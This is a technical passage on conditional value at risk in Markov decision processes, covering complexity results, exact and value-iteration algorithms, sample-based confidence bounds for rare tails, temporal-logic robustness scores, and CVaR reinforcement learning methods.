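For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a server, the cost of a run may be its long-run average cost per step. The first thousand steps don't affect this average, so the controller again doesn't need to remember a running total. Every run eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves, and the controller can achieve the lowest possible average within that group. Křetínský and Meggendorfer treat each group as a final state with that average as its cost, so the polynomial-time result still applies.

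Combined limits now require some memory. Suppose Steady keeps the system where it is, at an average cost of 5, while Chancy moves it permanently to another part of the system. A controller that takes Chancy with a positive probability at every step will eventually leave in every run, so it cannot keep three quarters of the runs in place. To do so, a controller must randomise once, at the start, and remember the result. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that two memory states are enough for limits on a single cost, provided that the controller may also update its memory at random.

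A controller that doesn't randomise may need far more memory, even in a system with three states. Suppose each attempt to move succeeds with probability one in a million, and the limits require about a quarter of the runs to move. A deterministic controller has to count about 290,000 attempts before it gives up. A randomising controller can give up with probability three in a million after each attempt, and needs to remember only whether it has given up.

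### Limits on several costs

A specification might set separate CVaR limits on injuries, property damage and delay. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that deciding whether one policy can meet all such limits is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

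Their proof uses the fact that the CVaR of a mixture of two policies is generally not the weighted average of their CVaRs. It translates 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, into an MDP. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. In the MDP, a random transition picks a variable and the controller declares it true or false. The run then moves to a random clause that this declaration satisfies. One group of limits requires runs to reach every clause with some minimum probability.

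A controller could cheat by declaring each variable true in half of the runs and false in the other half. To prevent this, each variable has a cost with the same structure as Steady and Chancy at α = 0.2. Either answer alone gives a CVaR of 5, but any mixture gives a higher one, so a limit of 5 forces the controller to give the same answer in every run. Limits on expected cost could not prevent mixing, because any mixture of two answers that meet such a limit also meets it.

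| Limits on several costs | Final-state costs | Long-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost only | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| CVaR, with or without expected cost | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| CVaR, expected cost and VaR | NP-complete | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard and belong to NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPSPACE those that it can solve with an exponential amount. The exact difficulty for long-run averages is still open. The policy for long-run averages may also need unlimited memory, even if all the limits are on expected averages. For final-state costs, two memory states with random updates are enough.

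These hardness results apply when the number of costs is unbounded, which makes them less important in practice. For final-state costs and any fixed number of CVaR limits, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm needs one VaR guess for each CVaR limit, so with ten final states, three limits require at most 1,000 linear programs, and two limits on the same cost at different tail fractions require at most 100. Checking a fixed policy takes polynomial time for any number of limits.

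### Costs that accumulate until a goal

For a system that incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal, Meggendorfer gives exact algorithms that need no time limit or discounting. In the simplest case, each step costs 1, so the total cost is the number of steps.

Fix a policy, and let $N_n$ be the probability that the run has not reached the goal after $n$ steps. Let $E_n$ be the expected number of steps still to come at that point, averaged over all runs, with finished runs counted as zero. The VaR is the smallest $n$ for which $N_n \le \alpha$, and for this $n$,

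$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = n + \frac{E_n}{\alpha}.$$

Every run in the tail takes at least $n$ steps, which contributes $\alpha n$ to the tail's total. All unfinished runs are in the tail, and their remaining steps contribute $E_n$. The other runs in the tail take exactly $n$ steps, so they contribute nothing further. Dividing the total by $\alpha$ gives the formula.

The grid robot, whose move east succeeds with probability 0.6, is still trying after $n$ attempts with probability $0.4^n$. This is 0.0102 for five attempts and 0.0041 for six, so the VaR at α = 0.01 is 6. A robot that is still trying needs another 1.67 attempts on average, so $E_6$ is $0.0041 \times 1.67$, or about 0.0068, and the CVaR is $6 + 0.0068/0.01$, or about 6.7. An implementation of the formula could use the wrong index, because Meggendorfer's paper at one point states the condition on $n$ one step too low. The lower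 index would give the paper's own example a CVaR of 8 instead of 7.875.

After $n$ steps, only the expected remaining cost matters, so the controller can switch to the ordinary policy that minimises it. The difficulty lies in the first $n$ steps, because $n$ can be exponential in the number of states.

Meggendorfer uses an example to show that the controller may need exponential memory. In each round, a run has to win a long series of coin tosses to get through, and otherwise it waits for the next round. Runs that get through face a choice between a steady action and one that is slightly faster on average but less predictable. The best choice depends on the round:

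- Runs that get through early finish before the VaR, so their choice has no effect on CVaR.
- Runs that get through late all belong to the tail, so they should take the action that is faster on average.
- In one round in between, only the slower runs belong to the tail. With suitable numbers, the steady action is better there.

The controller has to count the rounds to recognise the decisive one. With 20 fair tosses, the system has fewer than a hundred states, but about one run in a million gets through each round, so at α = 0.01 the decisive round comes after about 4.8 million others.

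Meggendorfer gives two algorithms for finding the best policy. One solves a linear program for each possible VaR $n$. The program's variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step up to $n$. The program requires at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the runs to finish by step $n$, and minimises $E_n$. The algorithm tries increasing values of $n$ and stops once $n$ exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far, because the VaR of an optimal policy never exceeds the CVaR of any policy.

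Meggendorfer shows that minimising the VaR first, and then the expected cost of the remaining runs, can give a CVaR far above the minimum. At α = 0.15, for instance, getting 85% of the runs to the goal as early as possible can leave the other 15% arbitrarily far from it.

The other algorithm is a form of value iteration. For each state and each $n$, it stores a convex polygon whose points are the achievable combinations of the probability of finishing within $n$ steps and the expected cost after that. It computes the polygon for $n+1$ steps by averaging the successor states' polygons for $n$ steps and combining the results for all actions.

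If the aim is only to minimise CVaR, the planner can drop the first of these numbers. By the threshold formula, $n + E_n/\alpha$ is never below a policy's CVaR, whatever fraction of runs has finished by step $n$. The planner can therefore store only the lowest $E_n$ for each state, which is the remaining-budget method with $n as the budget. That method never needs a randomised policy, which answers a question Meggendorfer leaves open. The polygons remain useful if the specification also limits the probability of taking more than $n$ steps.

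Both algorithms extend to other non-negative whole-number costs by counting accumulated cost instead of steps. Both take exponential time in the worst case, but the linear-programming method takes polynomial time when the lowest achievable CVaR is a number of polynomial size. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, had already found an exponential-time algorithm. It relies on a "saturation point", a level of accumulated cost beyond which the best action depends only on the state.

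Meggendorfer conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which would mean that every correct algorithm takes exponential time on some inputs. Nobody has proved this, but a result on a related problem suggests that it is hard. Piribauer and Baier report that it is already PSPACE-hard to decide whether some policy keeps the probability of exceeding a given cost below a limit. Replacing CVaR with variance would not help. In *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) study the expected total reward minus a multiple of its variance. They prove that deciding whether this score can exceed a given value is EXPTIME-hard, even if all rewards are non-negative.

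### Running times

Meggendorfer tested prototypes of both algorithms on an ordinary desktop computer, with α = 0.1 and a cost of 1 per step. In the grid models, a robot must reach its charging station but stand still whenever a wandering janitor comes close. FireWire and WLAN are models of communication protocols.

| Model | States | Lowest expected cost | VaR | CVaR | Time for expected cost | Linear programs | Value iteration |
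|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 8 | 11.0 | 0 s | 2 s | 0 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 16 | 17.6 | 1 s | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 22 | 23.6 | 2 s | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 39 | 40.8 | 15 s | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167 | 167.0 | 3 s | out of memory | 3 s |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 61 | 62.3 | 1 s | out of memory | 1 s |

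Value iteration is the practical choice. On the largest grid it took about 15 times as long as the expected-cost calculation, and on the two protocols it took no longer. But these models are favourable cases. The highest VaR is 167, so the algorithm needed few iterations, and in FireWire the tail hardly differs from the average. Recording a model's costs in cents instead of euros would require about a hundred times as many iterations.

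A separate test on a simple gambling model varied α down to one in a million. The VaR rose sharply for the smallest values of α, but each iteration became much faster because a single strategy was eventually best in most states. The linear-programming method took more than 30 minutes for a single value of α on this model.

### Costs that can be negative

Some systems can recover what they have lost, as a robot does when it recharges its battery, so their costs can be negative as well as positive. Piribauer and Baier prove that when such costs accumulate until the system reaches its goal, deciding whether a CVaR limit is met is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades.

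The Positivity problem concerns sequences in which each term is a fixed combination of the $k$ terms before it:

$$u_{n+k} = a_1 u_{n+k-1} + \dots + a_k u_n.$$

The Fibonacci numbers are an example, with $k = 2$ and both coefficients equal to 1. The problem is to decide, from the coefficients and the first $k$ terms, whether every term is at least zero. If some term is negative, a computer will eventually find it by calculating the terms in order. But if the first billion terms are all positive, a negative one may still follow, and no known method can rule this out for every sequence. Methods exist for small $k$, but even a method for $k = 6$ would be a major breakthrough in number theory.

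Piribauer and Baier turn any such sequence into an MDP. They use two states, here called Left and Right, and arrange the costs so that the advantage of Left over Right at each budget level equals one term of the sequence. They first rescale the sequence, keeping the sign of every term, so that the coefficients are small enough to serve as probabilities. To reproduce the recurrence, an action in Left leads back to Left with probability $a_i$ and lowers the budget by $i$. If $a_i$ is negative, the action leads to Right with probability $|a_i|$ instead, because swapping the two states changes the sign of the difference between them. Actions in Right follow the same rule with the states swapped. Another part of the MDP sets the first $k$ differences.

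At the start of a run, a random process raises the budget to some level, with a positive probability for every level. The controller then chooses Left or Right. Always choosing Left is optimal exactly when no term of the sequence is negative. Piribauer and Baier can calculate the CVaR of that policy exactly, so deciding whether another policy has a lower CVaR is equivalent to deciding whether some term is negative.

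The difficulty comes from the budget. With non-negative costs, the budget only falls, and once it is used up the controller minimises expected cost. When costs can be negative, the budget can recover, so the controller may have to account for infinitely many budget levels. The difficulty does not depend on a very small tail, since the proof works at α = 1/2. In the proof, two thirds of the runs end immediately at no cost, which keeps the VaR at zero whatever the controller does.

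Any algorithm that solved the CVaR problem would also solve the Positivity problem. So if the Positivity problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, the CVaR problem is undecidable too. This does not prove that the CVaR problem is undecidable, though it could be even if the Positivity problem is decidable.

The result applies to exact answers for runs of unlimited length. If the number of steps is fixed, only finitely many budgets are possible, so the remaining-budget method works even when some costs are negative. An approximate answer would also be enough unless the limit is very close to the lowest achievable CVaR. Piribauer and Baier mention approximation algorithms for several of the related problems they study, but not for CVaR. A designer can often avoid the difficulty by recording only harm, which is never negative. This is usually the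 better specification because it prevents a later benefit from cancelling an earlier injury.

### Checking the whole distribution

Some recent work on model checking goes beyond expected costs without treating CVaR separately. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) analyses the probability distribution of the total reward, so a verifier can check requirements such as a reward above $r$ with probability at least $c$. The paper describes such requirements as more general than limits on VaR or CVaR, which is true of the full distribution but not of any single probability limit.

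When a model is too large for exact methods, a verifier can estimate the result by simulating runs, which is called statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends this method from averages to quantiles and CVaR.

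## Estimating and learning a rare tail from samples

Statistical model checking also works when there is only a simulator, which can produce runs but not a list of transition probabilities. To estimate CVaR, a tester simulates $N$ runs, sorts their total costs and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. However, this average uses only $\alpha N$ of the runs, or 100 out of 10,000 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

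### What a batch of runs can miss

Controller A costs 1 in 99% of runs and 10 in the rest. If one run in 100,000 costs 100,000 instead of 10, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is about 110. The probability that a batch of 10,000 runs contains at least one of these 100,000-cost runs is $1-(1-0.00001)^{10000}$, or about 9.5%. A batch with none gives an estimate of about 10, far below the true CVaR. A batch with exactly one gives an estimate of about 1,010, far above it, because that run makes up a hundredth of the tail. The tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

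A confidence bound adds a margin for this kind of error. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a bound from earlier work by Wang and Gao. If the cost always lies between $a$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampled runs,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha N}},$$

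where $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha$ is the estimate from the sample. The margin depends on $\alpha N$, so a tail fraction one tenth as large requires ten times as many runs. For 10,000 runs, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the margin is 45% of the cost range. The standard bound on expected cost has a margin of about 1.4% for the same runs. Reducing the CVaR margin to 1% would take about 20 million runs.

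The formula works for any distribution, but the tester must know $b$, the highest possible cost, even if no run has come near it. In the example $b$ is 100,000, so the margin after 10,000 runs is about 45,000, which is far too large to check a limit of 20. Clipping every cost at 10 shrinks the margin to about 4, but the guarantee then applies only to the clipped cost, which counts the disaster as 10.

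Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use another bound, which needs $b$ but not $a$. It allows for a share of outcomes that sampling may have missed:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound is the tail average computed as if a share ε of all outcomes costs $b$ and the costliest sampled runs fill the rest of the tail. (The printed formula swaps the confidence level $1-\alpha$ and the tail fraction $\alpha$.) With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.012, which is more than the whole tail at α = 0.01, so the bound is just $b$, which the tester already knew. With 50,000 runs and α = 0.1, the bound becomes useful because only about 5.5% of the tail is assigned the cost $b$.

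Better formulas may reduce the number of runs needed, but only up to a point. Suppose that costs can reach 100,000 and the tester wants a margin of 10 at α = 0.01. A one-in-a-million event that costs 100,000 would add 10 to the CVaR. Fewer than about 3 million runs would miss it more than 5% of the time, so a tester who never sees it still can't rule it out with 95% confidence. The first bound above would need about 200 billion runs for the same margin.

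### Scores for temporal-logic requirements

Many specifications start from requirements on a system's behaviour rather than a cost function. For example, a robot may have to reach one region within two minutes, reach another a minute later, and never enter a third. Temporal logic expresses such requirements as formulas, which a run either satisfies or violates. Signal temporal logic (STL) also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement with some margin and negative if it violates it.

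Suppose a car must always stay within 2.25 metres of the centre of its path. At each moment, the score is 2.25 minus the car's distance from the centre in metres. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, so a run whose largest deviation is 1.5 metres scores 0.75, and one that deviates by up to 3 metres scores −0.75. "Eventually" takes the highest score over time, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. These rules can be combined to score long formulas.

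Lindemann and colleagues use the negative of the score as the cost and bound its CVaR from sampled runs. If the bound is zero or less, then, with the chosen confidence, the worst fraction α of runs has an average score of at least zero, and at most a fraction α of runs violates the requirement. The score may understate how far a run is from violating the requirement but never overstates it. Because CVaR is monotone, this error can only make the bound more cautious.

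They tested neural-network steering controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 1,000 runs each through a double left turn. The two best controllers both learned from an expert controller. One imitated its steering, and the other learned a control barrier function, which marks out safe states. The results for the 2.25-metre requirement, with 99% confidence, were:

| | Imitation | Barrier function |
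|---|---|---|
| Runs that meet the requirement | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Upper bound on expected cost | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Upper bound on VaR, α = 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Upper bound on CVaR, α = 0.15 | 1.44 | 1.82 |

The barrier controller is better on average but has a worse tail. Lindemann and colleagues clipped the cost at 1.25, and both CVaR bounds exceed that, so they are useless in absolute terms. The margin alone is 1.53, and subtracting it leaves sample CVaRs of −0.09 for the imitation controller and 0.29 for the barrier controller. Lindemann and colleagues call the CVaR bound very conservative and omit CVaR from their remaining tests. If the imitation controller's estimate stayed at −0.09, certifying a CVaR below zero with this formula would take nearly 290,000 runs.

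The formula that Cleaveland and colleagues use would have given the imitation controller a bound of at most 0.4 from the same 1,000 runs, which is still above zero but much more informative than 1.44. The VaR bound does certify that at most 15% of the controller's runs break the requirement. It needs less data because VaR does not measure how bad the violations are, so the bound does not depend on the highest possible cost.

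### The gap between simulator and system

More runs reduce the sampling error, but they do not make the simulator more accurate. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural networks to steer a small racing car around a hallway corner, using 21 laser beams to sense the walls. They simulated 50,000 runs per controller with each of three sensor models. The first was nearly ideal, the second lost five random beams for the whole run, and the third was trained to imitate readings from the real car. The cost is positive if the car comes too close to a wall. The table gives upper bounds on CVaR at α = 0.1 with 95% confidence.

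| Controller | Ideal sensor | Missing beams | Learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 2 | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 3 | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 5 | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

All six controllers pass with the ideal sensor and fail with the other two. Controller 1 ranks best with the ideal sensor but second worst with the learned one, while controller 6 moves from fifth to first. The 95% confidence covers only sampling error, so a tester who used only the ideal sensor would have certified six unsafe controllers and picked one of the worst.

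Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a bound on this gap. If the trajectories of two systems never differ by more than Δ, their CVaRs differ by at most Δ. If the difference is random, its CVaR can replace Δ, because CVaR is subadditive. In their test, this bound was far too cautious. For controller 6 with the learned sensor, the bound was 1.63, compared with 0.10 from direct simulation. They concede that estimating the difference requires runs of both systems, and a tester who has those can estimate the second system's CVaR directly.

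### Bounds from a mean and a covariance

A tester who distrusts the simulated distribution may still trust its mean and standard deviation. If a cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then, whatever its distribution,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

A distribution with two possible costs, the higher occurring with probability α, reaches this bound. At α = 0.01, the bound is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the CVaR of a normal distribution is only 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The gap arises because the bound must hold for every distribution, and it widens as α shrinks.

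The bound also needs the true standard deviation. For controller A, with its one-in-100,000 disaster, that is about 316, and the bound is about 3,150, although the CVaR is 110. In a batch of 10,000 runs without a disaster, the sample standard deviation is about 0.9, which gives a bound of about 10. If the sample misses the disaster, the bound is therefore as misleading as a direct estimate.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, applies the same idea to networks with several random inputs. Worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR that any distribution with the given mean and covariance can produce, where the covariance describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The method has three steps:

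1. Describe the inputs by a quadratic inequality whose worst-case CVaR is at most zero.
2. Describe each neuron by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. A common type of neuron, for example, outputs the larger of its input and zero.
3. Use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to find a combination of these inequalities that implies the safety requirement on the output.

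Because CVaR is monotone, the guarantee on the inputs carries over to the output. The second step may allow behaviour the network never shows, so the method can reject a safe network.

The first step is conservative for small α. If the inequality describes an ellipsoid around the mean, the ellipsoid must extend to a squared distance of $n/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and distance is measured in standard deviations. With two inputs and α = 0.01, this is 200, while the CVaR of the squared distance for normally distributed inputs is about 11.2. Kishida proves that for such ellipsoids the CVaR method gives the same result as an older method based on confidence regions. Unlike the older method, the CVaR method also handles other shapes, such as polytopes.

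Kishida took a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, gave it artificial inputs with the same mean and covariance as images of the digit 6, and measured how far its score for 6 exceeded its highest score for any other digit. In the worst 20% of cases, the average margin was 6.45 for uniformly distributed inputs and 4.28 for normal ones, but −0.09 for Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. Kishida expected the certificate to cover every distribution with that mean and covariance, but does not explain why this margin was negative. The paper also prints the requirement with the sign of the margin reversed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the certificate works for classifiers.

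### Learning from the worst runs

A learning algorithm has the same shortage of tail runs each time it changes the policy. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, use samples only to tune a system's parameters, with the aim of improving the worst 5% of STL scores. They then compute every state that the system can reach from any permitted start. The guarantee comes only from this second calculation, so sampling error may lead to poorly tuned parameters but cannot produce a false certificate. They note that a smaller α makes training less stable because very few samples affect each update.

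The CVaR policy gradient has the same problem. The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses actions at random according to adjustable parameters θ. After $N$ runs with total costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$, the algorithm computes the sample VaR, $\hat v$, and estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-\hat v)_+\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

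The inner sum is the direction that makes the actions of run $i$ more likely. The algorithm moves the other way, making the actions in the tail runs less likely in proportion to how far each run's cost exceeds $\hat v$. Every other run has weight zero, so at α = 0.01 the algorithm discards 99% of its data.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a second weakness, which Greenberg and co-authors named "blindness to success" in 2022. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 runs a car happens to slow down before a blind corner and avoids trouble. None of these runs is among the ten worst, so the update does not directly make slowing down more likely. It only makes the car's actions in the ten worst runs less likely.

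The gradient can also vanish. If a controller fails in 5% of runs and every failure costs 10, then $\hat v$ at α = 0.01 is also 10 and every weight is zero. The zero gradient estimate is correct, because reducing the failure rate from 5% to 2% would not change the CVaR. But it gives the learner no signal to reduce failures, even though the CVaR would fall once the rate dropped below 1%.

### Using the other runs

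Greenberg and co-authors propose sampling dangerous scenarios more often. According to Luo and Delage, this requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which a tester may have in a simulator but not on a road.

Return capping, which Mead and co-authors proposed in 2025, lets every run contribute. In terms of costs, it replaces any total below a threshold $v$ with $v$, and minimises the expected value of $\max(C, v)$. The ideal threshold is the VaR of the best policy, which the learner has to estimate. If $k_t$ is the cost accumulated up to step $t$, the charge for that step is

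$$\max(k_t, v) - \max(k_{t-1}, v).$$

Muni and colleagues' Q-learning uses the same charges in the undiscounted case. A run that stays below the threshold now has the lowest possible total charge, so the learner can identify it as a success.

Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR at α is the average of the VaRs at all tail fractions from 0 to α. VaR has a valid recursion for choosing actions, and a learner can use every run to estimate it. When a sampled cost exceeds the current estimate of VaR at α, the learner raises the estimate by a small step times $1-\alpha$, and otherwise lowers it by the same step times α. These changes balance when the cost exceeds the estimate with probability α. In a sequential problem, the learner compares the estimate for a state with the cost of the next move plus a randomly chosen quantile of the cost after it.

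Luo and Delage add a gradient based on these VaR estimates to the ordinary CVaR gradient. For any given policy, the average VaR equals the CVaR, so the combination leaves the objective unchanged. Optimising the two is not equivalent, however, because the VaR recursion optimises the action for each tail fraction separately, and there may be no single policy that is best for all of them. The extra gradient can therefore guide the search, but it does not guarantee finding the optimum. Luo and Delage report that their method learns from far fewer samples than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperforms other existing methods in their test problems. Like most policy-gradient methods for CVaR, it searches only among Markov policies, so it can miss the best policy.

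Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar VaR update for a different objective, the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. This objective treats ten bad days in a row the same as ten spread over a year. They prove that the estimates follow the changing policy during one continuous run. Their proof that the policy converges applies only if it comes close enough to a suitable locally optimal policy late enough in training. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer to the best CVaR on average than RED, an earlier algorithm.

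### How regret grows as the tail shrinks

Regret measures what learning costs along the way. It is the total gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policies that the learner actually used over $K$ runs. Ni and Lai bound it for a learner that never observes costs directly. After each run, a person judges whether that run was better than a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse up to $F$ of these judgements. If the transition probabilities are known, the regret is at most of the order of

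$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{F}{\alpha}\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a run, and κ is larger when the judgements respond more strongly to differences between runs.

Without false judgements, the average regret per run shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha K}$, so a tail fraction one tenth as large requires ten times as many runs to reach the same regret, as in estimating CVaR. False judgements do more damage as α shrinks, because the reweighting formula can multiply the weight of a single tail run by $1/\alpha$. With 10,000 runs and α = 0.01, the regret term from false judgements exceeds the other term once the adversary reverses more than ten judgements.

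To limit this damage, the algorithm gives less weight to judgements about kinds of runs that it has little data on, and it sets each weight before the judgement arrives. In experiments with four types of attack, the weighted algorithm had lower regret than the same algorithm without weights.

If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, the regret bound gains a term that grows like $\sqrt{K}/\alpha$. If α is one tenth as large, it then takes a hundred times as many runs to guarantee the same average regret. This is an upper bound, so a better algorithm or a sharper proof might reduce that number.
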